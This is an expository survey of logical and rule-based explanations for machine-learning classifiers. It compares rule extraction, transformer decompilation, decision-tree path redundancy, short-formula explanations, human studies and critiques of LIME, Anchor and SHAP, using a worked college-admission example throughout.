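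### Why the approach lost ground

The length of a rule list depends on the language the rules are written in. In the second MONKS problem, a standard test from the early 1990s, the task is to decide whether exactly two of six conditions are true. Towell and Shavlik write the answer as one M-of-N rule, "at least 2 and not at least 3", but writing it as plain conjunctions takes 15 rules of six conditions each. With the encoding that Lehmann and colleagues chose, it took 104 rules. The M-of-N form helps when many inputs matter equally, but a large network has many units whose weights can't be grouped this way.

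Depth makes this worse, because a decompositional method has to stack each layer's rules on top of the previous layer's to describe an output in terms of the inputs. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) therefore looked at each layer separately. They searched for the M-of-N rule that best predicts a unit from the layer below, penalizing complexity, measured by the rule's length in disjunctive normal form. For one unit in the first layer of an image classifier, a mild penalty changed the best rule from "5 of 13" to "3 of 4". This shortened the written-out form from 6,435 literals to 12 but made errors about 1.7 times as frequent. The simplest rule, with a single condition, made about five times as many errors as the "5 of 13" rule.

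In the inner layers of deep networks, researchers often found no rule that was both reasonably simple and accurate, and they concluded that extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. Extraction was much easier in the last layer, which computes the class scores. Rules that used as few as 3 of that layer's 128 inputs were often more than 99% accurate.

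However, the conditions in those rules are statements like "unit 17 is above 0.3". The hidden units in the DNA networks had names because Towell and Shavlik had built those networks from experts' rules. In a network that starts from random weights, nobody has assigned a meaning to unit 17, and it may respond to several unrelated things. Even a short, accurate rule about such units doesn't explain what the network responds to in its input. Many researchers decided that explaining hidden units with rules would not work and switched to methods that explain single decisions or only study how outputs depend on inputs.

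### Logic programs on top of a vision transformer

Recent work on transformers returns to rule extraction but builds the rules from different units. One way to get better units is to change the network. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe NeSyViT, which replaces the final classifier of a vision transformer with a layer of "concept" units, only a few of which are active for any image. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then produces a logic program, a set of if-then rules whose conditions refer to these units.

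Having few active units keeps the rules short, but somebody still has to look at the images that activate each unit and decide what it represents, and that description may be wrong. The rules also begin only at the concept layer, so they leave out how the transformer gets from pixels to concepts. Because the original classifier is gone, high accuracy would show that the rules work well as a new classifier, not that they describe the old one.

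### Rules for attention

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) use *sparse autoencoders* to study GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, without changing it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers also call these items features, so we call them SAE features to distinguish them from input features.

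An attention head lets a model use earlier words in a text. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, which add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information there. Friedman and colleagues describe when this average activates an SAE feature, using three kinds of rules:

- A *skip-gram rule* describes a pattern with a gap. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
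- An *absence rule* describes a pattern that suppresses the feature. "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A *counting rule* depends on how often something occurs, or on which of two patterns occurs more often.

All three can come from the same calculation. Suppose that at the word "speaks", before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, "Vancouver" has a weight of 3 and everything else together has a weight of 1. "Vancouver" contributes a value of 1 and the rest contribute 0, so the average is 3/4 and the feature is active. Now add "Montreal", with a weight of 8 and a value of −0.5. The average becomes (3 − 4)/12, which is below zero, so the feature is off. If "Vancouver" occurs twice, the average is (6 − 4)/15, and the feature is active again. (These numbers are invented.)

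The conditions in these rules are SAE features of the head's input. In the first layer, each input vector corresponds to one token (a word or part of a word), so the rules can name tokens directly. For example, one first-layer feature is mostly explained by "If" followed later by "then". Features in later layers have no such exact names, so one has to describe them with examples of text that activate them. Friedman and colleagues don't formally describe the output feature either, so even a rule with readable conditions can have an unnamed conclusion.

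To test skip-gram rules, the researchers sampled 100 features per attention head and used the rules to predict whether each feature was active. They report that around 100 rules describe most features well, though the fit is worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 pieces of text that activated a feature most strongly with 100 that didn't activate it at all, leaving out weak activations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so at 100 rules per feature, the sampled features alone would need about 1.4 million rules. Even a complete set of rules would predict SAE features, not the words the model produces.

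The absence rules are more interesting. One feature responds to web addresses, with "://" followed later by "com", but the word "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses the feature. Someone who only looks at texts that activate the feature would miss this exception. When Friedman and colleagues inserted such distractors into texts, the activation fell, and more copies lowered it further. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many features have a distractor, from over a quarter to a majority. In ordinary text, only 5% to 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram pattern also contain the distractor, so a rule that ignores it can still have high fidelity.

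### Turning a transformer back into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract descriptions of whole but very small models. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A program can compare positions, average information over them and transform the result at each position. Their version has two basic variables, the token at a position and the position's number. Both names come from the input, so nobody has to interpret hidden units.

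The method first translates the transformer into a program in this language. The translation is exact if layer normalisation, which rescales activations, can be replaced by linear operations without changing the model's behaviour. But the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method then removes parts that have little effect on the output and tries to replace learned tables of numbers with simple operations from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal".

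One possible program for finding the most common symbol in a string averages the token variable over all positions to get each symbol's share, then outputs the symbol with the largest share. For "abb", the shares are 1/3 for "a" and 2/3 for "b", so the output is "b". Huang and colleagues recovered a program of this kind from a trained model, as well as programs for copying strings and matching brackets. Such a program works for strings of different lengths, unlike a list of rules over fixed inputs.

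They count a program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the model's predictions at every position where the model was trained to predict. This is demanding for long strings, since one wrong symbol makes the whole string count as a failure. But it allows the program to differ from the model on up to one input in ten, and it isn't a proof, which some recent work on circuits inside networks does provide.

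The method often found short programs for models that also work on strings longer than those they were trained on. It didn't succeed for models that fail on longer strings, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on more tangled mechanisms. This fits the idea that a model generalises because it has learned a simple algorithm. However, a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might implement a short program using an operation missing from the library.

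## Are decision trees and rules already their own explanations?

Extracted rules can disagree with the network they describe. One way to avoid this is to train a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, instead of a network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for doing this when mistakes would cause serious harm. According to SPE's *Stop Explaining Black Box Models and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, an account of the argument for petroleum engineers, Rudin mainly objects that ad hoc explanations are only guesses about what a black box is doing. They can't have perfect fidelity, so they must be wrong somewhere, whereas an expert can inspect a readable model directly.

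This complaint doesn't apply to abductive explanations, because a solver proves them from the model itself. But they take too long to compute for large networks, so many people who like exact explanations still find Rudin's advice sensible. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) also recommend readable models, partly because exact explanations of them are quick to compute. They reply, however, that these models need explaining too, and they reject the common belief that the path an input takes through a tree already explains the decision.

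### Poor grades on the way to admission

Suppose the college draws its rule as a tree that tests grades (G) first. If they are good, the exam result (E) decides. If they are poor, the tree tests work experience (W), then the exam, and finally, for applicants who passed but have neither grades nor experience, whether this is a first application (F). The tree has seven paths:

| Path | Decision | Conditions that are enough |
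|---|---|---|
| G, E | admit | G, E |
| G, ¬E | reject | ¬E |
| ¬G, W, E | admit | W, E |
| ¬G, W, ¬E | reject | ¬E |
| ¬G, ¬W, ¬E | reject | ¬E |
| ¬G, ¬W, E, ¬F | admit | E, ¬F |
| ¬G, ¬W, E, F | reject | ¬G, ¬W, F |

Greg takes the third path. If we read it as an explanation, he got in because he has poor grades, has work experience and passed the exam. The first condition is unnecessary, and a reader could easily conclude that poor grades helped him. The path also leaves out his other abductive explanation, {E, F}, because it never tests F.

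Six of the seven paths contain an unnecessary condition. Testing E first, then F, G and W, gives a better tree, but three of its five paths still have one. Every tree for this rule has at least one such path. If a tree had none, each path to admission would be one of the rule's three prime implicants, E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ G and E ∧ W. The tree would need all three, since each covers an applicant whom the other two miss. But Greg satisfies two of them, so he would have to follow two paths, and every applicant follows exactly one.

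Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that, in general, a tree is free of unnecessary conditions only if its paths are prime implicants that don't overlap. They think this is very unlikely in practice. They also show how severe the redundancy can be, using the function that is true when at least one of m features is true. Whatever order the tree tests the features in, a true feature ends the path with a yes and a false one leads to the next test. The longest path to a yes therefore has m conditions, though the last alone is enough for the yes. Even the smallest possible tree has this redundancy, so better training can't remove it.

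### How much redundancy do real trees have?

Izza and colleagues trained trees of at most six levels with a commercial tool designed to produce interpretable ones. Of the 30 datasets they list, 27 gave a tree with at least one redundant path. The share of redundant paths had a median of about a third but varied widely. On a dataset of car evaluations, 86% of the paths were redundant, and they covered 89% of all possible inputs. On a dataset of printed letters, 1% of the paths were redundant, and on one of handwritten digits, none were.

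On average, 17% to 45% of the features in a redundant path were unnecessary, depending on the dataset, which is usually one or two features in a path of six. This flaw may be smaller than the paper suggests when it concludes that trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The problem looks worse in published trees that other researchers had presented as optimal and sparse. Between 55% and 75% of their paths were redundant, and one path had five conditions where two were enough. On some more complex datasets, the unnecessary features outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

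Removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds for training. The shortened explanation can also keep the path's own conditions, which is useful for numerical features. For example, "x₁ is at most 10 and x₂ is at most 4" is more informative than "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0", although both guarantee the same decision. This side of the dispute therefore recommends using the tree, but running a short program to remove redundant conditions from a path before showing it to anyone.

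That program returns one explanation, but there may be many more. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found that one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations under a single decision tree, some of which shared very few pixels. The figures below are medians over the decisions they examined, except the tree sizes, which are averages.

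| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Features in every abductive explanation | Features in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 1,230 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Spam | 536 | 15,712 | 50 | 9 | 68 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 507 | 14.8 million | 62 | 8 | 93.5 |
| Loans | 2,610 | 459 trillion | 157 | 8 | 226 |

The number of contrastive explanations stays manageable because each path to the other class yields at most one. For abductive explanations, Audemard and colleagues suggest reporting which features appear in all of them and what fraction contain each of the other features. In Greg's case, his exam result appears in every abductive explanation, his earlier application and his work experience each appear in half, and his grades appear in none.

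These trees had no depth limit, and a tree with 2,610 nodes is too large to be readable. Rudin's argument is about much smaller trees, so the table is best taken as a warning that a particular model can be unreadable even if it belongs to a readable family, such as decision trees.

### Taking the order out of the tree

McTavish, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, give a partial answer in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025). They accept that a tree can mislead, because it specifies an order of tests as well as a classifier. For example, two trees for "x₁ and x₂", one testing x₁ first and the other x₂, make identical decisions, but a standard measure of importance ranks the variables differently in each.

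Their method removes the order. It joins the paths that end in a yes into a DNF formula and simplifies this with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s that finds the prime implicants of a formula and picks a smallest set of them that covers every case. It then does the same for the paths that end in a no. Both trees for the college give the same result:

- admit if (E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ G) ∨ (E ∧ W)
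- reject if ¬E ∨ (F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W)

A term that the instance satisfies explains the decision, and McTavish and colleagues prove that such a term never contains an unnecessary condition. The formulas also help when information is missing, because the method returns a decision whenever the known features determine it. For example, if the college has lost Greg's grades, nobody can answer the first question in the tree that starts with G, but E ∧ W still shows that he gets in.

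A smallest formula can leave out some reasons. For example, (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) leaves out X ∧ Y. McTavish and colleagues therefore offer a longer form that lists every prime implicant, but this brings back the problem of having a large number of them.

They also measured how often equivalent trees occur. For a given dataset, they listed all sparse trees whose training score was within a fixed distance of the best, called the *Rashomon set*, and counted the different classifiers among them. On COMPAS, an average of 12,785 trees represented only 2,135 classifiers. On a dataset about shopping coupons, 666 trees represented only 55. So when a program returns one good tree, the order of its tests and the unnecessary conditions on its paths are often arbitrary.

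McTavish and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying a formula in this way is NP-complete, but they expect it to be fast for the trees they recommend, which have few leaves. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) warn that using Quine–McCluskey to decide whether two trees are equivalent may be unsound. One difficulty is that a function can have several smallest DNF formulas, so equivalent trees may produce different formulas.

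Several of these tasks can also be done without computing the minimal formula, which is the slow step. Two trees differ exactly when some path to a yes in one is compatible with some path to a no in the other, because an input can then follow both. Checking every pair of paths takes polynomial time. A similar check shows whether the known features determine the decision. Computing the minimal formula is more worthwhile when a person will read it than when a program only needs the answers.

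*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) keeps the tree format but reduces each group of equivalent trees to one tree in its sparsest form. This removes duplicates but can't remove all the unnecessary conditions, since even the smallest tree for "at least one of m features" has some.

### Short reasons for both answers

If the aim is short explanations, one could require them directly, whether or not the model is a tree. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) calls a family of classifiers interpretable if there is a fixed number k such that every decision by every member has an abductive explanation with at most k features. For Boolean classifiers, this holds exactly when the yes decisions and the no decisions can each be written as a DNF formula whose terms have at most k literals. The college's rule meets this condition with k = 3, since explaining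 an admission takes only two features but explaining the first-time applicant's rejection takes three.

A rule can require a far longer explanation for a rejected applicant than for an accepted one. For example, if the rule accepts applicants who satisfy (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ … ∨ (a₁₀₀ ∧ b₁₀₀), two features are enough to explain any acceptance. Explaining a rejection takes 100 features, one from each term, to show that every term fails.

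If every decision has an abductive explanation of at most k features, then every decision also has a contrastive explanation of at most k features. Given an input with the opposite decision, we can flip the original decision by copying over the values in that input's abductive explanation, which changes at most k features. The converse is false for parity, where changing any one feature flips the decision but every abductive explanation must include all the features.

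A tree of depth k satisfies the definition because no path has more than k conditions, but other classifiers satisfy it too. For example, two features are enough to explain any decision of (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d), yet a tree for it needs depth 4. Cooper and colleagues prove that k^k terms are always enough to describe the inputs classified as yes, however many features the data have. That is 27 terms for k = 3 and 46,656 for k = 6. The definition therefore guarantees that single decisions have short explanations, but it guarantees that a person could read the whole model only when k is very small.

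To find such formulas in data, they introduce *nested k-DNFs*. A nested k-DNF arranges its literals in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each term takes some number of literals from the left end of each row, at most k in total. To explain a negative classification, we need a false literal from every term. If we choose two from the same row, every term that contains the one further right also contains the one further left, so we can drop the one further right. An explanation therefore needs at most one literal per row, or k in total.

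They compared a simple learning method for these formulas with CART, a standard tree learner, on 11 small datasets. Each table cell below gives the tree's result first.

| Dataset | Accuracy, k = 3 | Accuracy, k = 6 | Leaves / terms, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.9% / 65.9% | 67.0% / 66.5% | 51.4 / 6.4 |
| Diabetes | 78.2% / 79.5% | 77.4% / 79.6% | 43.4 / 5.8 |
| Monks-1 | 83.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 91.2% | 11.0 / 6.0 |
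| Banknotes | 89.5% / 89.0% | 99.0% / 90.0% | 27.2 / 2.6 |
| Noughts and crosses | 72.4% / 70.1% | 92.3% / 77.6% | 33.8 / 15.0 |

Cooper and colleagues call the accuracies comparable. That is fair at k = 3, but at k = 6 the trees are well ahead on two of these datasets. Learning a formula for the negative class instead of the positive one helps only slightly with noughts and crosses (79.4%) and not at all with banknotes. The formulas are much smaller than the trees, although the difference is a little overstated because a tree's leaves cover both classes and a formula's terms cover only one. The learning method is a first attempt, and better ones may close the accuracy gap.

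### The shortest formula that explains

A second proposal drops the requirement that an explanation be a list of feature values. In *Explainability via Short Formulas*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022) explain a whole classifier with the shortest formula equivalent to it, and a single yes with the shortest formula that is true of the instance and entails the classifier's formula. They measure length by counting each occurrence of a variable, "and", "or" or "not". E ∧ W has three symbols and E ∧ ¬F has four, so E ∧ W is Greg's single best explanation.

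For a single decision, a list of feature values is already as short an explanation as any formula can be. Suppose θ is a shortest formula that explains Greg's admission. Greg matches exactly one of the combinations of values for θ's variables that make θ true. That combination is a conjunction of his own feature values. It entails θ, and therefore guarantees admission, and it uses each variable once. Jaakkola and colleagues show that this conjunction is never longer than θ once its negated features are gathered into one "not (p or q or …)" and any superfluous ones are dropped.

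By this result, a parity formula written with "and", "or" and "not" can't be shorter than the list of 100 feature values, because the formula is itself true of the instance and guarantees the decision. The rule "an odd number of features are true" is short in English because English has the word "odd".

Deciding whether an explanation of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and the search for smallest abductive explanations of neural networks is in the same class. If the classifier is in CNF and we only explain positive predictions, the problem becomes NP-complete, because we can check a proposed explanation one clause at a time. The same holds for a classifier in DNF and negative predictions. An insurer who only has to explain rejected claims may therefore face only the NP-complete problem, provided the rule is in the form that makes rejections easier to explain.

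Jaakkola and colleagues tried their program on the puzzle of placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. When they moved one queen to a wrong row, the program's explanation of the failure was either one misplaced queen or two queens that attack each other. A chess player would probably give the same explanation. They tested boards up to 24 by 24, and the running time tended to grow exponentially with board size.

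### Can people use formulas?

All of these proposals measure readability by counting conditions, terms or symbols. Experiments are needed to test whether these counts predict what people find easy to read.

In the classic experiment, from 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people learn to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three two-valued features, such as shape, colour and size, so up to symmetry there are six ways to divide them. People learned fastest when one feature decided the group, and next fastest when the rule was "exactly one of these two properties". Three kinds of rule that involve all three features came next, and parity of the three features was the hardest.

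The size of abductive explanations predicts the two ends of this ranking. Explaining a decision takes one feature under the easiest rule and all three under parity. Size predicts the middle less well, because every decision takes two features to explain under both "exactly one of two" and "at least two of three", yet people found the second rule harder. Soloviev and Halpern (2020), in *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, also find parity formulas the hardest, but they measure difficulty by how many unreliable tests of the variables somebody needs before making a reasonable guess about whether the formula is true. However, learning a rule from examples is a different task from reading a written one.

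The work of Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, is closer to that task. They built decision-making agents for highway driving, emergency triage and a finger-counting game called chopsticks, and rewrote the agents' logical explanations in the various forms used in knowledge compilation. The subject matter, the size of the formula and the presence of negated connectives all significantly affected how well people understood the explanations. The formal properties usually associated with interpretability were poor predictors of understanding. So choosing between a DNF and some other form may matter less than keeping the formula small. The result also complicates using symbol counts to measure how easy a formula is to understand, since "not (p or q)" saves a symbol over "not p and not q" by using a negated connective.

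Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, likewise found that some kinds of complexity hurt people's performance more than others, with consistent results across two subject areas and three tasks. A single count of conditions can't distinguish between these kinds of complexity.

The most discouraging results come from Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They gave 62 people rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds statements about time, such as "always" and "eventually", to the usual connectives. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rules or some plan could obey them and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases, and the rules appeared as a formula,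 indented English text or a decision tree.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned towards "valid", and were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

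Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

The 45% doesn't apply directly to abductive explanations. Temporal logic is harder than propositional logic, and the participants had to reason about every plan the rules permit. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped once they had found one winning plan. With an abductive explanation, the solver has already searched for exceptions, so the reader of "E and W guarantee admission" doesn't have to. If anything, the experiment is a reason to leave such searches to a solver rather than expect a manager or a regulator to check a classifier by reading its formula or tree.

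None of these experiments gave people abductive explanations of a trained classifier's decisions. Izza and colleagues justify short explanations by citing general limits on human cognition, and in their own experiments they measure the number of features and the running time. A simple, direct test would show one group Greg's full path and another only E ∧ W, then ask both to predict what the college would do with other applicants. The second group should be less likely to think that better grades would have hurt Greg. But they would also know less about the rest of the tree, and might do worse on applicants who don't resemble him.

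## How do logical explanations compare with feature-importance scores?

The most widely used explanation tools run a classifier on many inputs and estimate which features mattered to a decision, without proving anything about the classifier. This works for any model, including neural networks far too large for a solver. Among these tools, researchers most often compare LIME, Anchor and SHAP with abductive explanations.

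LIME (2016) makes many altered copies of the instance, runs the classifier on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. Copies close to the instance count most, because the sum only has to approximate the classifier there. The weights are the explanation, so a large positive weight on Greg's exam result would mean that passing the exam pushed the classifier towards admission.

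Anchor (2018), also called Anchors, returns a set of the instance's feature values instead of weights. The set's *precision* is the share of inputs with those values that get the same decision. Anchor estimates precision from samples and searches for a set whose precision is very likely above a threshold such as 0.95. An anchor is therefore meant to be a δ-sufficient set.

SHAP (2017) uses a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features. The worth of a set S of features is the classifier's average output when those features keep the instance's values and the others vary:

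a(S) = E[κ(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S]

We fix the features one at a time and record how much each one changes this average. A feature's score is its mean change over all possible orders. The scores always add up to the difference between the instance's output and the overall average. Computing them exactly is usually too slow, so the SHAP tool approximates them.

### Do the short explanations hold?

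In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained boosted trees on five datasets and explained every distinct instance with LIME and Anchor. LIME requires the user to set the number of features it returns, so they used the size of an abductive explanation. They then used a solver to search for an input that fits the explanation but gets a different class.

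| Dataset | Not sufficient (LIME / Anchor) | Sufficient and minimal (LIME / Anchor) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% / 80.5% | 30.8% / 17.9% |
| Lending | 24.0% / 3.0% | 75.6% / 97.0% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 94.1% / 99.4% | 1.3% / 0.2% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% / 84.4% | 7.5% / 13.9% |
| German credit | 85.3% / 99.7% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The remaining explanations were sufficient but contained an unnecessary feature.

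Anchor's explanation for one prediction can also fit inputs that the model classifies differently. For example, a small model of animal species classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail. A sufficient explanation needs six conditions, including having a tail and no legs.

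Ignatiev and colleagues also repaired the failed explanations. Their program starts from the whole instance and tries to drop the features that Anchor left out before those it included, so the result tends to stay close to Anchor's explanation. The repaired explanations are longer. On the German credit data, Anchor's explanations averaged 2.2 features before repair or shortening and 9.0 after.

Some of the counterexamples may be impossible inputs, and many failures disappeared when Yu and colleagues excluded inputs that break rules found in the data. A more basic objection, at least for Anchor, is that its explanations are only meant to hold for most inputs, so it seems fairer to check whether their stated precision is accurate.

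Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues made that check in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They trained small binarized networks on three of the datasets and encoded them as formulas. They then used an approximate model counter to estimate how many inputs fit an anchor and how many of those get the same class. The precision is the second number divided by the first, which would be 7/8 for Greg and the anchor {E}.

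Anchor's precision estimates were around 0.99 on all three datasets. Precision calculated by counting inputs was lower by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.34 for income, so on the income data a typical anchor held for about two thirds of the inputs it covered. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differ from the instance in at most half of the other features, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20. Part of the remaining gaps may arise because the counts treat every combination of values as equally likely, while Anchor's samples follow the data more closely. A user who reads "0.99" is unlikely to know which population of inputs it refers to.

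### A score for Greg's poor grades

Scores are harder to check because a number like 0.06 implies no guarantee. Critics of SHAP therefore use a weaker test. They call a feature *relevant* to a decision if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. By the hitting-set duality, a relevant feature also occurs in at least one contrastive explanation. E, F and W are relevant to the decision about Greg, and G is not.

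Suppose all 16 applicants are equally likely, and count admission as 1 and rejection as 0. To find the score of Greg's poor grades, we look at each point at which we might fix them:

- If we fix G first, the chance of admission falls from 7/16 to 6/16, a change of −1/16. G comes first in a quarter of the orders.
- If we fix G immediately after E, the chance falls from 7/8 to 3/4, a change of −1/8. This happens in one order out of 12.
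- At every other point, fixing G changes nothing.

The score is therefore (1/4)(−1/16) + (1/12)(−1/8) = −5/192. The same calculation gives 91/192 for E and 11/192 each for F and W. The four scores add up to 9/16, the difference between Greg's outcome of 1 and the average of 7/16.

So an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. A relevant feature can also get a score of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two true-or-false features that outputs a number. If x₁ is true, the output is 1. If x₁ is false, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is true and −0.5 when x₂ is false. For the instance in which both features are true, {x₁} is the only abductive explanation, because x₂ makes no difference as long as x₁ stays true.

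The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its score, the mean of the two changes, is 0. For x₂ the changes are 0.5 and 0, so its score is 0.25. Only x₂ has a nonzero score, even though x₁ is the only feature that matters. Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous function of two real-valued features with the same problem, so it isn't limited to models whose outputs jump between a few values.

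Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva made the general argument in two 2024 papers, *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* and *Explainability Is Not a Game*. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) notes that most earlier criticism of SHAP concerned the results of existing tools. These examples use exact scores, so a better approximation wouldn't help.

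The ranking can also mislead. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) adapts a decision tree from one of those papers. The tree has four true-or-false features, and when all four are true, the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}. Features 1 and 2 both score 0, feature 3 scores −0.042 and feature 4 scores −0.208. Someone who trusted the ranking and wanted a different decision would start with feature 4. But changing only features 3 and 4 can never alter the decision, while changing either feature 1 or feature 2 can.

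This case depends on how the classes are numbered. The instance is in class 1 and the scores add up to −0.25, so the average class number must be 1.25, and the tree must have a class numbered above 1. Renumbering the classes would change the scores without changing the tree's decisions. A SHAP user could avoid this by explaining one class at a time, with an output of 1 for that class and 0 for any other.

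Even then, the ranking can place an irrelevant feature above relevant ones. Suppose another college admits anyone with a scholarship, a recommendation, or both good grades and work experience. One applicant has everything except a recommendation. The abductive explanations are {scholarship} and {grades, experience}, so the missing recommendation is irrelevant. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally likely, the scholarship scores 27/192, grades and experience score 11/192 each, and the missing recommendation scores −13/192. Ranking by absolute size therefore puts the missing recommendation second, above grades and experience.

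### Average influence is a different question

The best defense of feature-importance scores is that they were never meant to measure relevance. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2021) compute both kinds of explanation in *ASTERYX*. They write that symbolic explanations show why a model gave a certain label, or what would have to change to get a different one, while numerical explanations show how much a feature influences the prediction.

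On this view, −5/192 is a correct score for Greg's grades, because poor grades lower an applicant's chances on average. Greg was going to get in anyway, but his abductive explanations don't show that his grades counted against him, which somebody advising next year's applicants would want to know.

Létoffé and colleagues call scores "misleading" if they give a nonzero value to an irrelevant feature or zero to a relevant one. Such scores are therefore misleading by definition, and the criticism matters little to anyone who wants to measure average influence.

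The reply is weaker for the model with x₁ and x₂. There x₁ scores 0 because two influences cancel out, but a reader will naturally conclude that x₁ had no influence. The researchers whose work SHAP builds on read a zero the same way. If x₁ were a protected feature such as gender, an auditor who relied on the scores would clear a decision even though changing the person's gender would reverse it.

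Published defences of SHAP tend to be more practical. Létoffé and colleagues quote one based on the tool's "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries reported in leading journals, and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. The citations are indeed no evidence that the scores are right. A discovery confirmed by later experiments is some evidence that the scores are useful, at least for suggesting what to test, but a bank that owes a rejected applicant a reason has no later experiment to show whether the reason was wrong.

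It is also unclear how much readers would gain from better scores. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) showed people explanations resembling feature scores for a simulated AI whose true rule the researchers knew, and asked them to predict its decisions. Fewer people predicted accurately when the explanations were less correct. But even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

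### Scores built from sufficient sets

Shapley's method works with any rule that assigns a worth to each set of players. In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues blame the problems on SHAP's use of average output as the worth. They propose a different game, in which a set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it isn't.

We again fix Greg's features one at a time, but now we give all the credit to the feature that first makes the set sufficient. F gets the credit only when it comes after E and before W, which happens in one-sixth of the orders. W gets it only when it comes after E and before F, which happens in another sixth. E gets it in the remaining two-thirds, and G never does. Political scientists have used this calculation since 1954 to measure voting power, by counting how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

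A feature's score in this game is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. If adding a feature makes a set sufficient, the enlarged set contains an abductive explanation, and that explanation must include the new feature. Conversely, removing a feature from an abductive explanation leaves an insufficient set, so the feature gets credit in at least one order. No other order can cancel this credit with a negative contribution, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The score also doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered.

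The table compares Greg's scores under both methods with the share of his abductive explanations that contain each feature:

| Feature | SHAP | Sufficient-set game | Share of abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (passed the exam) | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1 |
| F (has applied before) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| W (has work experience) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| G (has poor grades) | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Computing the share requires listing all the explanations, and there may be trillions. The sufficient-set game doesn't need this list, but it loses information that SHAP keeps. Its scores are never negative, so they can't show that Greg's grades counted against him. It also gives no value to a set that guarantees the decision for all but one input in a million.

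Computing the new scores exactly is still an open research topic. A program called nuSHAP estimates them by drawing random orders of the features and checking when the set becomes sufficient. For complex models such as neural networks, it checks only whether the set is sufficient within a sample of inputs. This is fast, but a feature that is irrelevant in the sample may be relevant to the classifier.

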